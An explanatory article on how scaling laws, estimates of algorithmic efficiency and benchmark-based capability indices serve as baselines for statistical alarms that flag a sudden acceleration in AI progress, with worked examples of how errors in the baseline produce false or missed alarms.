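# Scaling laws and efficiency trends as the baseline for detecting divergence in AI indicators

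## How an expected relationship turns a measurement into an alarm

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) through indicators, such as a model's score on a set of test questions, the amount of computation used to train it, or the price of running it. A divergence alarm is a rule that flags an indicator when it departs from its expected value by more than a set amount. The expected value comes from a baseline, which is a relationship fitted to earlier data and used to predict the next observation. In AI, the baseline is usually a formula linking a model's error to the computation spent on training, an estimate of how fast training methods improve, a trend in the price of a given level of performance, or the past rate of progress carried forward.

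One reason to want such an alarm is that AI systems may take over much of AI research, and capabilities may then rise much faster. A rule that detected the change within a few months would leave more time to respond. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, proposes using its own index of model capabilities for this purpose. However, the alarm depends on the difference between measured and expected values, so a mistake in the baseline can affect it in the same way as a real change in AI.

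### Residual, standard error and limit

The observed value minus the value that the baseline predicts is the residual. Whether a residual is large depends on how widely observations normally scatter around the baseline, so analysts divide it by a standard error, the typical size of the residual when nothing unusual is going on:

z = (observed − predicted) / standard error

The limit is the value of z that triggers the alarm, commonly 2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, z will be above 2 or below −2 by chance about one time in twenty.

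In an invented example, a new model scores 8 points higher on a capability index than the best model of six months earlier, with a standard error of 2 points. An analyst who expects 8 points of progress a year predicts a gain of 4, so the excess is 4 points and z is 2.0, which triggers an alarm. A colleague who expects 15 points a year predicts a gain of 7.5, so the excess is 0.5 points and z is 0.25, which is too small to trigger one. The two analysts have the same data and differ only in the baseline they use.

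Even the z of 2.0 is too high, because it ignores uncertainty in the expected rate. Suppose that the 2 points cover only the noise in the index, and that the estimate of 8 points a year has a standard error of 3. Over half a year, this adds an uncertainty of 1.5 points to the prediction. Independent errors add as squares, so the full standard error is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, and z falls to 4 / 2.5 = 1.6, which does not trigger the alarm. The uncertainty from the rate also grows with time, reaching 6 points after two years, while the noise stays at 2.

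Forecasters often leave out uncertainty about the model itself. In the guide *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) warns that the textbook formulas assume that the model is true and its parameters are known. Chatfield cites Draper's comparison of ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to predict the 1990 oil price. None of the ten prediction intervals contained the actual price. Only about 20% of the variance in the prediction came from uncertainty about the future within a chosen model, the only source analysts normally count.

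*Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post by the statistician Rob Hyndman on the blog Hyndsight, reports that for a widely used family of forecasting models, intervals meant to contain 95% of later observations contained as few as 71% to 87%. An alarm built on those intervals would go off falsely 13% to 29% of the time instead of 5%.

Factories face the same difficulty with control charts, which sound an alarm when a production process drifts. Users have to estimate a chart's alarm limits from a reference sample of normal production, so the false-alarm rate differs between users who follow the same rule, as Does, Goedhart and Woodall point out. Yet many evaluations of these charts assume a known baseline, according to the literature review *Effects of parameter estimation on control chart properties*.

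### The quantities behind AI baselines

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) and exceeds 10²⁶ for the largest models.

Loss is a model's average error in predicting text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually follows.

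A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. In its simplest form, the avoidable part of the loss falls by the same fraction each time compute grows tenfold, though researchers have had to correct the fitted constants. Analysts can therefore calculate the expected loss for a given amount of compute before anyone trains the next model, then use it as a baseline for the measured loss.

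Algorithmic efficiency is how much less training compute a method needs than an earlier one to reach the same performance. If a new method reaches an old score with a fifth of the compute, the gain is fivefold. The name is slightly misleading, since better training data also count towards the gain.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, using methods five times as efficient as those of the reference date, has an effective compute of 10²⁶ operations. It should perform about as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using the reference date's methods.

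That last step holds only if the gain is the same at every scale. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, the new method's line must run parallel to the old one, shifted to the left. An Epoch AI newsletter essay describes an experiment in which the lines were not parallel. It compared a modern Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. When gains grow with scale, a model's effective compute depends on the scale at which the gain was measured, so two analysts can assign the same model quite different values without either making an arithmetic error.

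### Building a capability index

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, and any single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) soon becomes too easy to tell new models apart. Weak models score near zero on a hard benchmark and strong models score near 100% on an easy one, so each benchmark separates models only within a narrow range of ability. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale.

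The method resembles item response theory, which designers of school examinations use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict the score as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope sets how sharply the score rises around that point. On their scale OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4, the formula predicts 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. With a slope of 1 the predictions would be 40% and 66%.

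Capability, difficulty and slope can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues searched for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used neither dates nor training compute, so the index has no built-in trend. Exam designers work with individual questions, but the index treats each benchmark as a single item, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

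The scale has no natural unit or zero. Predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved, or if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale, those models were less than one unit apart. A rate of 15 points a year is therefore fast or slow only relative to another rate on the same scale, which is why an alarm based on an index compares rates of progress.

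Comparing slopes requires one point on the index to represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale, and whether it does depends on the curve assumed to link capability to benchmark scores. With the S-curve above, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is the same step in capability as going from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well but makes the first step about 1.5 times as large as the second. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals. This is a stronger reason to distrust small bends in an index trend than large ones, because any reasonable curve keeps most models in the same order and preserves the broad rise. The choice of benchmarks seems to have a modest effect on the trend. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random a hundred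 times, the median yearly rate was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 in the full data, although the range ran from 0.43 to 0.64.

### Four ways a baseline can be wrong

A baseline has the wrong functional form when its shape does not match the process it describes. A straight line fitted to accelerating growth will fall further below it every year. Effective compute assumes parallel scaling lines, so it will mislead if the real lines diverge. The usual symptom is a long run of residuals with the same sign.

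The expected relationship can also have the right shape but the wrong rate. This error matters especially when gains compound. An analyst who assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year expects a ninefold gain after two years, while one who assumes a tenfold yearly gain expects a hundredfold gain. Both assumptions are defensible, since published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

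A wrong reference period, the stretch of past data used to calculate the expected rate, is harder to recognise because the calculation itself may be flawless. Ho and colleagues find that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year if the data begin in 2023 and by 0.42 if earlier models are included, so progress that matches the shorter trend looks about 30% too fast against the longer one. Either choice is defensible, because the early data are sparse, but a recent reference period may already include the speed-up that the alarm is meant to detect, which would raise the expected rate and hide the speed-up.

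Finally, the input data can be wrong. Developers often do not disclose training compute, so outsiders estimate it. Benchmark scores from different sources come from different test set-ups, and some benchmarks contain faulty questions. Epoch AI fits all the values in its index jointly, so new benchmark results can also shift the scores of old models that nobody has retested, which shifts the baseline.

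Each of these mistakes can cause either false alarms or missed ones. If the baseline rate of progress is too low, normal progress can trigger an alarm, and if it is too high, a real acceleration can go unnoticed. In the invented example, 8 points in six months is 16 a year. If the true earlier rate was 8 a year, progress has doubled, and the colleague who expected 15 has missed it. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but increases missed ones.

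Ho and colleagues measured this trade-off for one such alarm. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, then fitted a line with a single bend to the scores of models that set a new record. The alarm triggered if the slope ratio, the later slope divided by the earlier one, exceeded 2. With moderate noise, it detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and an eightfold increase made detection take about four times as long. When they ran the procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it gave a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54%.

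The method's speed and its false alarms probably share a cause. Two or three months after a bend, there are few record-setting models from which to estimate the later slope, and the procedure also chooses the date of the bend to fit the data. With a 38% false-alarm rate, the value of an alarm depends on how rare real accelerations are. Suppose an acceleration occurs in 10 of 100 periods and the alarm never misses one. It will go off in those 10 periods and in about 34 of the 90 periods without one, so more than three in four alarms will be false. The researchers recommend the method only as a prompt for further investigation. On the actual record, it found a slope ratio of 1.95, just under the limit.

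### The precedent of the output gap

Economists have been able to check their baselines against decades of later data. The output gap, a residual in the sense used above, is the difference between what an economy produces and its trend, or potential, level. Governments and central banks consult it when they decide whether to stimulate or restrain the economy. They need it for the current quarter, and an AI alarm also depends on the most recent data, but the trend is hardest to estimate at the end of the data.

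In *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2002) asked how well estimates made at the time matched those made in hindsight. They used eight methods to estimate the trend in United States output, ranging from a straight line to statistical models that also use inflation. For every quarter from 1966 to 1997, they applied each method to the data available in that quarter and compared the result with an estimate based on data from early 2000. They also made a third set of estimates, using the revised data only up to each quarter, to separate the effect of revisions to the data from the effect of re-estimating the trend once later quarters were known.

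Later revisions to the output gap were about as large as the gap itself. In their November 2001 working paper, Orphanides and van Norden divide the typical revision by the typical size of the final gap. The ratio ranges from 0.69 to 1.32 and exceeds 1 for six of the eight methods. Depending on the method, the estimate made at the time had the wrong sign in 22% to 49% of quarters. At the bottom of the 1975 recession, the straight-line method showed output far below trend, but in hindsight the same method put output roughly at potential. The errors were also persistent, so they did not average out over a few quarters.

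Corrected data explain only a minor part of the revisions for most methods. With the straight-line trend, the typical total revision was 5.1% of output, and data corrections alone accounted for 1.4%. Most of the error came from the trend. Growth had slowed after 1973, and methods that assumed a constant long-run rate overestimated expected output until enough later data had accumulated to lower the trend. Adding information about inflation did not help, because the extra parameters introduced their own errors. Estimates by Federal Reserve staff in the 1980s and early 1990s needed revisions of similar relative size, so the errors were not due only to the simplicity of the methods.

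*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues in reply that an imprecise estimate can still be useful if its stated uncertainty is accurate. Of the four methods in the original tests that produce standard errors, two had revisions significantly larger than those errors implied. In the worse case, a typical revision was 4.0% of output, while the average standard error was 1.3%. The other two methods had standard errors wide enough to be consistent with their revisions, but their 95% bands included a gap of zero in virtually every quarter from 1966 to 1997, through several recessions. An alarm set to go off when zero fell outside the band would therefore almost never have done so.

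## The law linking training compute to loss, and its corrections

The baseline for a language model's loss is a scaling law. Researchers have made two major corrections to the best-known scaling law since 2020, and each changed which training results looked surprising.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on up to 23 billion tokens (the words and parts of words a model reads and predicts). The loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and compute. When nothing else limited the model, each doubling of the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and each tenfold increase in compute lowered it by about 11%.

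Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. With ten times the budget, a developer should make the model more than five times as large but use less than twice as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

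The same paper gave reasons to expect the law to fail eventually. Its formula lets the loss fall towards zero, although nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that two of their trends would eventually conflict, because the loss predicted from compute would drop below what the slowly growing amount of text allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. DeepMind's Gopher was within that range in 2021, using about 6 × 10²³ operations.

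### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one analysis, they set nine compute budgets, the largest 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes on each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models couldn't make full use of the text and larger ones were trained on too little of it. The best size grew with compute C as C^0.49. Two other analyses gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. All three estimates imply that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate.

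Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its compute budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine, and the new law predicted a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for that budget. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%.

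Chinchilla's lead over Gopher is an anomaly under Kaplan's law. The law puts the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at about 485 billion parameters, or about 800 billion without an adjustment for how much text the model processes per training step. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Gopher is close to that range on the lower estimate, but Chinchilla is only a seventh of the recommended size and should have done worse. An analyst using Kaplan's law would have looked for some unexplained advance. The law fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, so Chinchilla's lead is consistent with that baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) counts the move to Chinchilla's balance of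 model size and training data as a 3.7-fold efficiency gain by 2023, one that depends on scale.

The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of dividing text into tokens. Its training text, over four times as long, was also more likely to include some of the test passages. A smaller experiment avoided most of these problems. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ operations each, one with 4.7 billion parameters, the best size according to Kaplan's law, and one with 2.8 billion, the best size according to their own. The smaller model reached the lower loss.

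Chinchilla also beat a baseline set by 73 forecasters. In 2021, they predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the second figure in March 2022. Neither scaling law could have been used to judge whether that was surprising, since both predict loss, not exam scores.

### Why the two exponents differed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues because of the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the parameters change at each stage of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, whatever its length. Two papers from June 2024 found that this choice made little difference.

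*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces most of the gap to how each team counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. They left it out of both model size and compute because their trends looked cleaner without it. The table grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows roughly as the cube of the width, so the table's share falls from about half of a 20-million-parameter model to almost none of a very large one. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are, and the best model size then appears to grow faster with compute than it does.

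To check this, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training runs over Kaplan's range of model sizes, counting parameters and compute as Kaplan did. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. In the simulation, the relationship under Kaplan's count is a curve that approximates a power law only over a limited range. Kaplan and colleagues' power law described their own range fairly well, but it became inaccurate when others extrapolated it beyond that range.

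Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's set-up in real training and then corrected it one step at a time, using over 900 runs in all. On a dataset of web text, they began with an exponent of 0.84. (Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 before adjusting for the amount of text per training step, which brought it down to 0.73.)

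Porian and colleagues first counted the compute of the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a probability. Kaplan and colleagues had left it out, omitting about 10% of the compute for larger models but about 90% for the smallest. Including it lowered the exponent to 0.71. Porian and colleagues then shortened the warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had fixed it at 3,000 steps, so long that some small models reached their best stopping point before it ended. Making the warm-up grow with the model lowered the exponent to 0.60. Matching the later decline in the learning rate to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, lowered it only to 0.57. Finally, Porian and colleagues dropped that decline and tuned the optimiser's settings separately for each model size, which gave 0.50.

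The two papers weight the causes of the discrepancy differently, partly because Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues tried to explain the raw exponent of 0.88. Both papers arrive at a corrected exponent of about 0.5.

At the lowest budgets, a better warm-up and better tuning each lowered the loss of small models by up to 0.5, but they hardly mattered at larger budgets. A line fitted to badly tuned small models is therefore too steep, and a well-trained large model will seem to fall short of it. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction of Kaplan's set-up, undercounting the small models' compute happened to offset their excess loss. The resulting curve of loss against compute almost coincided with the fully corrected one, although the same mistakes badly distorted the advice on model size.

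### The refit of Chinchilla's formula

Of the three exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, 0.46 came from fitting a formula for the loss itself. This is the version that an analyst needs as a baseline:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. At the best split of a fixed compute budget, shifting a little compute between model size and data does not lower the loss, which requires aA/N^a = bB/D^b. Substituting D = C/6N shows that the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, the exponent is 0.5. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, extends this derivation to a law in compute alone, L = E + K/C^k, where k = ab/(a+b).

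The published constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla itself was trained on 20, in line with the paper's other two analyses. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The data were not public, so they recovered 245 runs from a chart in the original paper. Each point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs that used very little training text for their model size and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

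Hoffmann and colleagues had printed

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

and Besiroglu and colleagues obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The refitted formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter and gives a size exponent of 0.51, so all three analyses now roughly agree.

Besiroglu and colleagues identified two causes. First, the original paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849, the value in its source files, to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, the fitting program had a fault, which the original team confirmed. The team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the program stopped before it reached the best constants.

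The same fault explains the strangely narrow error bars. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated uncertainty by refitting the formula to random samples of their runs, but each refit also stopped early, close to where it started. They reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably used fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues' own refit has a standard error of about 0.02 on that exponent. For models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, their refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

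### One measured loss, four predictions

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute and splits the increase evenly, so that parameters and training tokens each grow about 32-fold, to 2.2 trillion and 44 trillion. The table compares the losses predicted by four sets of constants, including the unrounded ones from the source files and those from a version of the refit that keeps the five excluded runs. The last column shows the residuals for a hypothetical measured loss of 1.82. Because lower loss is better, a positive residual means the model did worse than predicted.

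| Constants | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Chinchilla | 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute | Residual if the measured loss is 1.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 2.58 | 1.94 | 1.78 | +0.04 |
| Original, unrounded | 2.53 | 1.92 | 1.77 | +0.05 |
| Refit | 2.53 | 1.97 | 1.86 | −0.04 |
| Refit with the five runs kept | 2.53 | 2.01 | 1.92 | −0.10 |

The new model performs worse than predicted under the original constants, which might suggest that scaling has stopped working. Under the refit, it performs better than predicted, and an analyst might suspect an unreported advance in training methods. Disputes over whether a large model has fallen short, such as the one over OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2025, can therefore depend on which constants are used to predict its performance.

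Both readings could trigger an alarm. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point. With that as the standard error, z is about +2.1 on the printed constants and −2.1 on the refit, just past the usual limit of 2 in opposite directions. But the refit's E also has a standard error of 0.03. Combining the two gives a standard error of about 0.036 and a z of −1.2 for the refit, which would not trigger an alarm. This calculation is rough because errors in E are correlated with errors in the other constants.

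The unrounded original and both versions of the refit agree on the small model's loss of 2.53 because the model lies within the range of the data. They differ in how they divide that loss between the floor, E, and the two penalties. The floor is 1.69 in the unrounded original, 1.82 in the refit and 1.89 in the refit with the five runs kept. Small models' losses are too far above the floor to show which value is right. At 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the penalties shrink to between 0.03 and 0.09, so the predicted loss is almost entirely the floor. Including the five unusual runs, out of 245, changes that prediction by 0.06.

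The example also assumes that the new model uses the same kind of text as Chinchilla and divides it into tokens the same way. Kaplan and colleagues point out that some of the constants depend on how a developer divides text into tokens, so a loss reported by another company may not be comparable.

### How far the law can be trusted

The general form of the law has a good record. Kaplan and colleagues found regular trends over eight orders of magnitude in compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues used their version to choose a successful model trained with 190 times the compute of their largest fixed-compute experiments. They also repeated the fixed-compute analysis on two other datasets, one of web text and one of code, and got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) deliberately perturbed the original analysis in a range of ways and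 found that the recommended balance between model size and amount of training text held up.

Predictions of the loss itself have also worked for small extrapolations in compute. Porian and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum loss to the results from their tuned models, then trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times their largest earlier compute budget. Its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. Curves fitted to their less carefully tuned runs extrapolated poorly, so they suggested that a predictable trend is a sign of good training settings.

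Lu argues that the law has carried over remarkably well as developers changed their architectures and moved to less precise arithmetic. Lu defines compute as the work a standard, dense version of the model would require, and counts any trick that gets the same result with fewer resources as an efficiency gain. This is a reasonable way to keep the baseline stable, but it makes the law harder to contradict, because an analyst can always attribute a departure from it to efficiency.

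The law is weaker over long extrapolations. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) asked how many different curves fit the same runs about equally well. The usual method searches from a grid of initial guesses and keeps the best result, which may not be the best possible. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead divide the range of possible constants into boxes and calculate the smallest error that any constants in each box could achieve. They discard every box that can't beat the best fit found so far and split the rest into smaller boxes. The procedure ends with a fit that is provably close to the best within the range searched.

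They applied the method to four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. The usual search had produced errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. They then looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as the usual result, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, that equals two and a half to four and a half years of progress.

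A better search would remove only part of that spread. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose errors were both within 1% of the minimum but whose implied compute differed 75-fold. The curves differ much less in predicted loss, because they are so flat at large scale that a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute. An alarm that converts loss into effective compute will therefore be far more sensitive to the choice of fit than one that uses loss directly.

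The formula may also be slightly wrong. *Skaling* (2026) tested it on Farseer, a large collection of runs. It accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its errors were about three times as large far outside the fitted range as within it. When the fit used only a subset of the runs, they were about four times as large. A modified formula, which changes how the effects of model size and data combine, roughly halved the errors within the range. Far outside it, the modified formula was hardly better when fitted to all the runs (2.32 against 2.46), but much better when fitted to only the subset (1.57 against 9.82). Hoffmann and colleagues had earlier seen signs of a bend in their data. Straight lines through the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best results had different slopes, and they warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size for very large compute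 budgets.

As of late 2026, the advice to grow models and data together is well established, and a carefully fitted curve can predict the loss of a somewhat larger model. For a model hundreds of times larger, an analyst needs the range of losses predicted by all the curves that fit the earlier runs almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei's method can calculate this range for any chosen scale. A loss within the range is not evidence of a change, even if it is far from the single curve that a developer published.

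## Estimates of how fast training algorithms improve

A scaling law describes how much extra compute improves performance with a given set of training methods. Developers keep improving those methods, so a baseline for future models must also include how fast the methods improve. According to the best-known estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which means algorithmic efficiency nearly triples each year.

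Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) derived that figure in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* from about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula to the losses that models of different sizes and dates had reached on three standard text datasets, because they couldn't compare old and new methods at the same scale. Nobody in 2012 had trained a model with as much compute as models used in 2023.

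### How time enters the formula

They started from the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow with time:

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and n and d are yearly growth rates. A later date therefore has the same effect as a larger model and more text. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up, and effective compute doubles every ln 2 / (n + d) years. In a hypothetical case where effective model size doubled every 28 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

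The preferred version of the formula also gave 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. This interval corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold gain per year.

The formula assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate and that all developers have equally good methods on a given date. Most importantly, it assumes that gains are the same at every scale, since the effective sizes of N and D change over time but the exponents a and b do not. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time. These predicted held-out models almost as well, so the data did not show whether gains depend on scale.

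Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. The paper warned against taking this figure literally, since no comparison in the data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold, and some innovations probably help large models more than small ones.

The central estimate is still eight months, but its uncertainty has grown. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues presented a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold per year.

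Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, challenged the assumption that all developers are equally efficient. If the developers who trained on the most text in any given year tended to use it least efficiently, the fit would understate the value of extra text and attribute the difference to the passage of time. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that this makes progress look about nine times too fast. In the invented example, effective data would double every nine years instead of every year, and effective compute every 22 months instead of every 8.4.

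### Which innovations account for the gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They swapped out one innovation at a time in a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so their benefits partly overlap.

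Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. That brought the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

They attribute the shortfall to scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with roughly 2 to 30 million parameters and fitted a law in compute alone, L = 1.9 + K/C^k, to each design. The exponent k was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed the exponent.

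They extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from an LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's law gives a 352-fold gain, and correcting the balance between model size and data gives the 3.7-fold gain mentioned earlier. All other innovations together give 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of the total when gains are counted in doublings. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain over the same years might be only 20-fold.

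Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated that the Transformer contributed just a 7.2-fold improvement, equal to less than two years of progress. In their formula, the Transformer could lower the loss only by a fixed percentage, so any growth in its advantage with model size would probably have been counted in the yearly trend instead.

The experimental total is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8-fold for a halving every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues describe the remaining gap as 6.5-fold, but the 22,000-fold extrapolation begins in 2014. Eleven years of halving every eight months would give about 93,000-fold, so the gap over matching dates is closer to 28-fold. The experimental total also ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year, when Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in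 either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed.

### Why the rate depends on the reference algorithm

If an efficiency gain grows with compute, yearly measurements will show progress as compute increases, even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods but increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twofold when measured against an ordinary Transformer, so the second comparison gives a rate of progress of zero.

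Both rates are correct. The first shows how much compute a developer would need today to match the latest model using 2012 methods. The second shows whether current methods are improving on the ones they replaced, so it is more useful for detecting a speed-up in research.

A rate measured against an old reference also reflects past growth in compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If that growth slowed, measured efficiency gains would slow too, even if researchers kept inventing at the same pace. A sudden increase in compute would speed them up, and an analyst who multiplies compute by efficiency would see both factors rise because of the increase in compute alone.

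*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual estimate to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to more labour or capital. The standard model is

capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, calculated as whatever remains after dividing capability by compute. The same work sets out an extreme alternative:

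capability = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If T stops growing, capability rises until A equals T and then stays at T², however much researchers improve A afterwards. This plateau would be hard to predict from past data in which A and T rose together. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) is more cautious, treating past scale-dependent gains as weak evidence that past rates are a poor guide to future ones.

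### Anson Ho's response

In a February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, accepted much of the criticism and called Whitfill's argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He agreed that his formula left out scale dependence, which probably explains part of the measured progress.

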